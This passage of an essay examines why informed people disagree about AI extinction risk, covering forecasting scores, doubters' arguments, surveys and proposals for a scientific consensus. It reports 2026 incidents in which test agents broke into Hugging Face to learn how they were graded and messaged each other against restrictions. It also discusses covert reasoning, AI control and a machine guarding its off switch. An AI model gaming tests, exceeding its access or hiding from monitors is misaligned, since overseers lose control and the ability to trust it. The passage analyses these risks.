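One would expect this if newcomers held default attitudes that a good presentation could easily change. But they had heard only Soares, a committed speaker who also co-wrote the study. Some may have felt pressure to agree, or answered with the talk fresh in their minds and returned to their earlier views a month later. The newcomers also became more confident than anyone else, though they can't have formed a considered opinion in an hour.

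Before the event, audience members who had read more about the subject were not significantly more worried than those who had read less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that study generally leads to worry, because the audience was so self-selected.

### How the tournament's forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

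| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Language models improved faster than expected at all these tasks for much the same reasons, so the four results together may be little stronger evidence for the specialists' view of AI progress than one result alone. If the results had been independent, they would have favoured that view by about 65 to 1.

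Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups were no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change. FRI also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction.

The scores therefore don't show that the specialists' 3% is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. They matter most to people whose doubts depended on slow progress. One doubter in the 2023 project said in a video call that their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because dangerous AI would take a long time to arrive. Someone who reasons this way should worry more when AI arrives early, but a mathematics score is little evidence against the view that AI will absorb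 human values from its training.

FRI's researchers had expected this difficulty. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit the subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few short-term events are good proxies for long-term ones. More of the questions have answers due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

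### Why the disagreement lasts

Shallow engagement explains some of the tournament's result but much less of the 2023 project's. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach than the doubters' 80 hours. If 80 hours is too few, the same standard applies to the concerned, who spent less than half as long on the project, and to most people who worry about AI after reading one book.

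Different starting assumptions are a better explanation. Suppose a doubter starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and a concerned person starts with 25%, and both learn something three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The doubter moves to 0.3% and the concerned person to 50%. To get from 0.1% to 25%, the doubter would need evidence more than 300 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and people rarely get evidence that strong from a conversation.

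In the 2023 project, the doubters tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. People can examine such starting points too. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

The groups also had different standards for speculative argument. Doubters distrusted arguments with many untested steps, and pointed out that each step needed for extinction could fail. The concerned thought that survival required many things to go right. If an outcome requires five conditions, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is 33%. That would be the chance of catastrophe on the doubters' reasoning and the chance of survival on the other group's, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing which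 outcome should be the default.

The doubters are right that long theoretical arguments often fail when tested, and the concerned are right that past cases are a poor guide to something without close precedent. Superforecasters may also be too confident that change will be gradual, since most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that could be settled within two years. Karger and colleagues suspect that people also look for confirmation of their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-term forecasts, though not short-term ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

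This also happens outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of scholars who had done research with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often collect new data together, which FRI's participants could not do for an event decades away.

After so much shared reading and argument, 0.12% and 20% can hardly both be good estimates of the same risk, but we can't tell from the disagreement which group is wrong. It does show that people can understand the case for AI catastrophe without ending up worried. Since both doubters and the concerned have examined the arguments, knowing that someone has done so doesn't settle whether they are right.

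Deferring to both groups doesn't settle the question either, because an outsider would still have to choose how to combine their forecasts. A simple average of the two final medians is about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds, as FRI did to combine opponents' forecasts of the cruxes, gives about 1.7%. The outsider would also have to decide how much weight to give 22 people selected for their disagreement.

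## Have leading doubters answered the arguments since 2023?

Some leading doubters have answered the arguments since 2023, while others still dismiss the subject in a phrase. The best recent replies are longer and more specific than most from before 2023. Two doubters, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have said publicly where they were wrong.

Many of the newest statements are responses to a series of warnings from inside AI companies. Franzen (2026) describes these warnings in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and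 governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

### Two premises that 2026 overtook

Before 2023, many doubters relied on the belief that very capable AI was a long way off. Alexander (2026) mentions in passing, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2026. ESPAI respondents in 2023 had expected this kind of task to take AI the longest.

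Doubters also used to say that AI systems have no goals. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that other agents used an old wiki to message each other despite restrictions on doing so. These agents planned and chose actions for their effects, which is all that the second step of the five-step argument requires.

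Neither event shows that catastrophe is likely, because proving a theorem is different from outwitting governments, and the agents did little lasting damage. But doubters now need a reason for doubt that holds even if AI is very capable and pursues goals.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun accepts more of the argument than his interviews suggest. A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, reproduces slides in which he wrote that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He presented his work on safety as a way to solve the alignment problem. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably not from language models.

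His answer is a different kind of machine, which LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, described as "steerable and safe". Such a machine would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible plans, and then carry out the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

A plan has a high task cost if it fails to do what people asked, and a high guardrail cost if it breaks a built-in rule, such as one against hurting anyone. When the guardrail costs are large enough, the machine will never break a rule to finish a task. LeCun disputes the third step, misalignment, because people would write the objectives directly into the machine instead of hoping that training produces them.

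The best reply is that a guardrail covers only the harms its designers thought to describe and the machine can predict. A rule against injuring people wouldn't stop a robot from locking a door so that nobody could reach its off switch. Yoshua Bengio made the general point in July 2024 that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI more capable than people does what its developers intend. His essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, goes through the common objections one by one.

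LeCun has partly answered this reply. He compares the problem to aeroplane safety, which engineers achieved through careful design and regulation, without a perfect theory in advance. He added in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and dominate people (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). If he is right, engineers will be able to learn from small failures. However, a machine of the kind LeCun proposes would search for whichever plan best met its objectives within its rules, so unlike an aeroplane, it could find ways round its own safety features.

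His design also has little bearing on the AI that companies are running now, most of which is based on language models. He defended those systems on different grounds in Seoul, saying that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. Software is a large exception, because the agents used their software skills to break into Hugging Face.

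In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the incident didn't worry him. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Few people dispute that OpenAI's precautions were poor, but the company presumably didn't intend its agents to attack another company for the answers to a test. If the agents were doing what they had been asked to do, the request didn't match what OpenAI wanted, which is the third step of the argument. The bad sandboxes are an example of the fifth step, in which people fail to prevent the problem.

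LeCun's explanation resembles an argument that critics often make in the press. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call it the argument from human frailty, one of three they reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It holds that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as carelessness, so people should correct those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every failure counts as human frailty, the claim is true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They add that people would have to study the takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and might not be able to overcome those failings in time.

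In the same interview LeCun said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, that some suffer from "paranoia", and that Amodei is "deluded". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he warned that talk of extinction is making some teenagers depressed. He may be right, but that isn't evidence against the risk of extinction. These remarks are much weaker than his technical arguments, but they are what most newspaper readers will have seen.

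### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have produced the most complete alternative to the case for catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They distinguish intelligence from power, and doubt that AI can greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as persuasion or forecasting political events, where chance limits what anyone can do. They also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore disagree mainly with the fifth step, though they also doubt part of the first.

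*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies, since a new kind of agent could also spread slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor corrected some misunderstandings and explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

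Their fullest statement on safety, more than 13,000 words long, came after the Hugging Face incident. It lists their mistakes more plainly than most people on either side of this dispute have listed theirs. They write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, as opposed to after release. They say they also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could improve in a single field such as hacking.

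They still reject the idea that an agent acting against instructions is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They also think money is better spent on **AI control** than on alignment. Control means limiting the harm an AI can do even if its goals are wrong, for example by restricting its access to other computers and monitoring what it does. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones.

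Narayanan and Kapoor also see the incidents as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. This is good evidence that people get some warning, but not about agents that hide their traces well, because undetected incidents go unreported. Many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If they do, the visible incidents would stop being a reliable guide.

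They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace, but this also depends on companies and governments investing in it, and they admit that they had overestimated the companies. Someone more worried could accept almost everything in the essay and still expect the investment not to happen. This is a considered disagreement about how institutions behave, and evidence from the next few years could help to resolve it.

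### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the probabilities that both camps quote. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the three ways a forecaster might justify a figure to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have counted small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to offer a personal judgment and point to a good track record.

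They argue that a track record can't help with very rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters each know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even if the true figure is one in a million. The first is clearly better. But if they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher under the logarithmic rule, a standard measure of accuracy. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

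These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule. No forecaster has a record nearly that long, so the argument still holds. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to choose the higher end of their range.

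This is a strong case against treating 5% or 25% as a measurement. It isn't an objection to any of the five steps, and it applies equally to very low figures. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or nothing would reduce it. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor propose acting on specific dangers that people can study. That is sensible when a danger has been identified, but it helps less against one that nobody has foreseen.

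### Pinker and Alexander

The longest public exchange of 2026 was between Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. In one ending of that forecast, an AI that seems aligned kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker's earlier comments were brief. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling such discussions "unmoored" from psychology, evolutionary biology and real AI.

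Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward quick put-downs, but he restated his reasons for doubt there. His first was that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This is an objection to the first step.

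Alexander answered that his case needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He quoted Pinker's predictions. In 2022 they had both discussed a language model that couldn't add one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Later models solved those problems and far harder ones. Alexander also pointed out that the models best at translation tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasts, so their abilities rise together to some extent.

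Pinker was wrong about the models, but part of his argument doesn't depend on them. Even a very clever machine would have to wait for some experiments, which could slow it down. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, as he says, a machine that is bad at many things may still be dangerous because of the few it does well. Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated AI's progress in hacking because they hadn't allowed for how uneven its skills could be.

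Pinker (2026) replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a roughly 52-minute read that also covers consciousness, altruism and rationality. In a satirical review, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) notes that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. They disagree about how dangerous it is. Alexander puts the chance that it kills everyone at 25% to 30%, and Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points".

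Pinker had used a different argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, writing that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, automate the economy that supplies it with chips and power, give it access to weapons, and then fail to turn it off. They could stop at any of these points. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested that people would notice what was happening and switch the computers off. By 2023 he had changed his mind and said AI could threaten humanity's existence, though he was thinking mainly of people misusing it.

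Swoboda and colleagues agree that the choice of whether to build a superintelligence is a real checkpoint. They doubt that the later ones are, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money, manipulate its operators and obtain what it needs. Their reply relies heavily on Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as a machine that surpasses people at almost everything, since such a machine can get past the later checkpoints almost automatically. Pinker denies that this all-round superiority is realistic, so a reply that assumes it won't persuade him.

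### Thorstad on runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad has answered part of the case in academic journals. His paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. He argues that such an explosion requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and gives several reasons to expect it to slow down instead. Good ideas become harder to find, a single step that nobody can speed up will delay the whole process, and hardware runs into physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess. He finds that the main arguments for an intelligence explosion don't overcome these reasons.

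This does very well on the engagement checklist. But, like Toby Walsh's 2016 objections, it affects only one route to the first step, and it matters more for the fifth step.

He also addressed the fourth step in a working paper, *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, arguing that formal results about power-seeking, like those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, don't establish that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. Most public doubters never discuss these results.

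### Mitchell and Ng

Melanie Mitchell joined LeCun at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 to argue against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who said that AI research poses an existential threat. The audience moved slightly towards Mitchell and LeCun, though most still disagreed with them at the end. As Pinker said of such events, winning the audience's vote doesn't show that a side was right.

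In an April 2024 interview with El País, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell called the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She rejected the third step, saying she didn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. But in the interview she gave only this conclusion, without her 2021 argument for why a machine that understood human values might also care about them. The 2026 incidents show that an AI can have considerable skill without the restraint its makers wanted. They don't refute her, since she could say that agents that cheat on a test aren't superintelligent.

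Andrew Ng's position has hardly changed. He told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that extinction warnings are "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In December 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. To get that figure from the five steps, someone would have to give each step an average probability of about 4%, assuming the earlier ones hold. If they treated the first step as certain, the other four would have to average a little under 2%. Those are very confident estimates about questions on which researchers are divided.

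Ng has given a reason at least once. In December 2023 he wrote that he had connected GPT-4 to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and never got it to use the function. That was a fair test of the story in which a machine takes an instruction too literally. But GPT-4 was far weaker than the AI described in the first step, and the test didn't examine what an agent does when it meets an obstacle during a long task.

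More often he explains why other people are worried. *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter in his newsletter, The Batch, says large companies have used fear to get governments to burden their competitors, and some entrepreneurs have used it to attract investors. He believes the same happened in 2026. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, examined that September's warnings and found that they spread through imitation rather than coordination.

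Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the best reply. He points out that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He adds that such a plot would be very foolish. LeCun agrees on this point, since he called the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Some companies may still have exploited the fear once it was widespread, but that wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken.

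### Misplaced priorities

At a conference in June 2023, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru described talk of existential risk as a diversion from the harm AI is already doing, by people who also invest heavily in the technology. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made a similar case after Coxon's resignation, and mentioned data centres and AI weapons. Thorstad has written that companies can use talk of existential risk to look responsible.

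None of this contradicts any of the five steps. Someone could accept all five and still think that biased software or false arrests deserve more attention this year. The objection counts against the warnings only if they draw attention away from present harms, and people can check whether they do.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to check it and found little support. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the release of ChatGPT explains that better than talk of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Interest in AI ethics, measured by web searches and funding, held steady or grew. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act lists both disinformation and loss of control among the risks it covers.

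The evidence is thin, however, and one of the paper's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of extinction. The evidence also predates September 2026, when Coxon's post reached 150 million views. Bengio argued in a 2024 essay that society should deal with both kinds of harm. That is a reasonable goal, but regulators have limited time, and nobody has measured what the latest warnings displaced.

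### Which doubts have their holders examined?

The table sorts the main doubters by their fullest statements.

| Doubter | Steps disputed | Main reason | Best reply | Was it met? | Kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 3, 5 | Engineers can build in objectives and guardrails | Guardrails cover only foreseen harms, and current AI lacks his design | Partly | Examined |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 1, 5 | Power takes more than intelligence, and problems appear early | Companies may not adopt controls, and later agents may hide | Partly | Examined; corrected an outdated premise |
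| Thorstad | 1, 4 | Growth slows, and the theorems prove too little | AI can surpass people without an explosion | Partly | Examined |
| Pinker | 1, 5 | Intelligence is many limited skills | Models have improved across many skills at once | He replied at length | Examined; some premises outdated |
| Mitchell | 3 | A superintelligence would care about human values | Understanding values isn't caring about them | Partly, in 2021 | Examined earlier, since given in a phrase |
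| Ng | None clearly | The warnings serve companies' interests | The same people warned before they had companies | No | Mostly a phrase |
| Gebru | None | Present harms matter more | Society can address both | Partly | About priorities |

The same person can seem to belong in different groups, depending on which statements a reader sees. LeCun has a considered position on guardrails, but someone who saw only the quote "zero concerns" would put him with Ng. Interview answers tend to be short, so a fair judgment of any doubter has to start from their longest work.

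### The same test for the warnings

Coxon's warning spread much further than any of these replies, but it contains little argument. He reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, says that Coxon's roughly three years at the two companies let him testify to what his colleagues thought, but not to whether they were right. Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy, though he accepts that AI brings many real risks. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon didn't say what people should do.

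By the checklist's standards, Coxon's central claim is no better than Ng's phrase about science fiction, because it gives a conclusion without the steps that led to it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% has the same weakness when people quote it alone, although his research gives him much more to draw on than most people who repeat it have.

Bengio has done better, because he answered the objections in writing and has since revised his view. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic after a period of feeling desperate, as his nonprofit, LawZero, worked on a safer way to build AI. He and LeCun now both hope that a better design will solve the problem, but they disagree about whether anyone should feel safe before someone has shown that it works.

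Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a full argument for catastrophe in their book and answer many objections in an online supplement. One page of the supplement, *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, names LeCun and Ng as scientists who disagree, and says that some of the field's most eminent scientists "wave the concerns aside without articulating much in the way of counterargument". That is a fair description of Ng's recent interviews, but it is unfair to LeCun, who has proposed a design and defended it for years. It would be even less fair to Thorstad or to Narayanan and Kapoor, though Yudkowsky and Soares may not have had them in mind.

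The same page compares AI to a bomb that physicists have somehow grown without understanding it. Most of the imaginary physicists ask for a halt, and the rest say, "That sounds ridiculous!" No serious doubter would accept that reply as a statement of their position, so the comparison fails the first question on the checklist.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that such deep disagreement is a sign of an immature field. That is a good reason not to feel reassured by LeCun, but it is also a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of the outcome, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer that engineers who don't understand a powerful machine are much more likely to make it fail than to make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that engineers usually learn from smaller failures first.

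## Has the wider field examined the question since 2023?

AI researchers as a whole have examined parts of the question. Many now work with systems that were hypothetical in 2023, and scientists at the leading companies openly discuss loss of control. But apart from Severin Field's small survey, hardly anyone has tested whether researchers know the arguments, and no institution has been responsible for leading the field to a conclusion.

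### Surveys since 2023

The ESPAI would be the best place to look for a change, because Katja Grace's team asks the same questions each time. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon". Grace was still describing them that way on 30 July 2025, in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The results don't seem to have appeared since. The published series therefore ends in October 2023, with a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, and can't show how later events affected researchers.

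The largest survey published since then is by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who received more than 4,000 responses. Many of their questions were about values and policy. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. About four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% were in favour. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to expect more benefits than risks.

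These figures suggest a divided field, but only 4% of the people invited to the UCL survey responded, against 15% for the 2023 ESPAI. Grace adds that the UCL team's choice of whom to invite was not transparent, and that the team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She runs the rival survey, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the low response rate is a serious weakness. When so few of those invited reply, a small difference in people's willingness to answer can distort the result. If half of a field favours rapid development, and 5% of those people reply but only 3% of the others do, supporters will make up 62.5% of the sample, however large it is.

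The UCL team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes from the answers that researchers mostly aren't. An open question avoids putting extinction into respondents' heads, which critics accused ESPAI of doing. But it measures what worries people most, not what they think could happen. A researcher who gives AI-generated misinformation a 90% chance of doing serious harm, and extinction a 5% chance (ESPAI's median), could sensibly name misinformation.

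The two surveys are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that many researchers won't rule out catastrophe but don't think about it much, as one would expect of a default attitude.

The AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 of the association's members, an improvement on the 2009 panel, which reported only its own participants' conclusions. Of the members who replied, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That casts doubt on one route to very capable AI, though they answered before the advances of 2026. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people could fully control it. This was a question about policy, and someone who thought the danger serious could still oppose such a halt because full control might never be achieved.

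In a Delphi study, researchers ask experts for estimates, show them a summary of the group's answers and then ask again, so the experts have at least some reason to reconsider. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from several countries assessed 24 risks. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. For several risks, they still put the chance at 10% or more if people took practical measures to reduce the risk.

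The study's idea of a catastrophe was much broader than extinction. A million deaths would count, and so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single cyberattack might cause. Even so, the estimates are startling when taken together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

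Many of the risks overlap, so the true figure would be lower. It would still be worth asking the experts whether they accept the total their separate answers imply.

In early November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Comparing this result with the AAAI's 70% doesn't show that the field has changed its mind. "Slowing or stopping" combines a mild policy with a drastic one, as Oren Etzioni combined "more than 25 years" with "never", and the AAAI had asked about a halt with a particular condition attached. The headline figure shouldn't count for much without the sample, the response rate and the exact wording.

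*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of AI experts in the United States and China, and predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". It also predicts that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent, and faster if experts discuss them with each other. That may be right, but agreement that comes only after an accident would be too late to help prevent it.

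### Who brings a field to a verdict?

Climate scientists have had an institution for forming consensus, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988. AI researchers have nothing similar, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) by Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University. He finds that the field has many ways to produce evidence, a few ways to bring it together, and none to form a consensus about it. He writes that most AI researchers have never actively worked on a consensus, and that until recently little depended on whether they had one.

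The International AI Safety Report is the best attempt to bring the evidence together. Governments commissioned it at the UK's AI summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on the first full edition, published in early 2025. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. The writers use both peer-reviewed and other sources, and judge whether each is original, influential and open about its methods and limitations.

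The 2025 edition describes the disagreement about loss of control without trying to settle it. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it serious enough to deserve attention. This records dissent fairly and is more informative than the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism", but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view or which of the five steps the sceptics reject. The report is good evidence that a few dozen well-read people have examined the question and still disagree, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of researchers who had no part in it.

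Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to take on the missing task by borrowing from the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate scientists to the IPCC, and a smaller group of experts chooses authors from among them, considering geography and discipline as well as expertise. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote, and outside experts review the drafts several times. Where the authors can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms for ranges of probability. They can also set out alternative interpretations, and they publish dissenting comments.

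A process like this would meet several of the conditions that make a consensus trustworthy. Publishing dissent also makes it harder to present a united front like the one the American geneticists presented over radiation in 1956. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so it could reach far beyond those who already work on AI risk.

The proposal has weaknesses too. Many people who attend NeurIPS work for companies with an interest in the outcome, and those companies pay for much of the conference. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they do when the conference reviews papers, but a verdict on AI catastrophe could cost the companies far more than a rejected paper. Machine-learning researchers also have no special knowledge of how governments behave, which matters for the fifth step. Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts could fragment the consensus,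 which is a reasonable concern if the aim is to present a single position. But two panels that worked separately and reached the same conclusion would give an outsider better evidence that the experts are right than one panel would.

Bommasani wrote his paper before the United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI, and added a note doubting whether the panel would be able to do much. The panel has since written a brief on misalignment and the risk of losing human control. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the brief, which uses the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as evidence.

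Ordinary research has moved in the same direction. ICML, another leading conference, included a workshop on self-improving AI in its 2026 programme. Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, analyses at length the possibility that I. J. Good raised in 1965. Its 22 authors are academics and company scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Eric Horvitz, who set up the 2009 panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. People can write about what would follow from an intelligence explosion without thinking one likely, and many researchers still reject the idea. But it is now respectable to work on the question, which it was not when Horvitz's panel met.

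### What a signature shows

Joint statements have done more than any survey to shape what the public thinks AI experts believe. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures refuted the claim that nobody who understood AI took the risk seriously. But the statement gives no argument, and people could readily sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

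The statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is longer and more specific. In it, employees of leading AI companies warn that their employers may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" such research. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and a later version has 1,386. The signers don't ask for an immediate pause or mention extinction.

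A signature shows that someone was willing to support a text in public, but not how they came to agree with it. Suppose 20% of a company's staff have studied the case for AI catastrophe, and 40% of those people sign. Among the rest, 30% sign because colleagues they respect have signed. Out of every 1,000 employees, 80 who have studied the case sign, along with 240 who haven't. Only 25% of the signers have examined the arguments, which is not much more than the 20% of all staff who have.

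When the 2026 statement had 1,171 signers, 76 of them, or about 6%, had added comments to their names. Their reasons vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion and compares it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, fears that work on misuse and misalignment will fall behind as new models arrive every few weeks. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentions the liberties and prosperity of the free world. Laura Weidinger of Google writes that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, society should introduce it deliberately.

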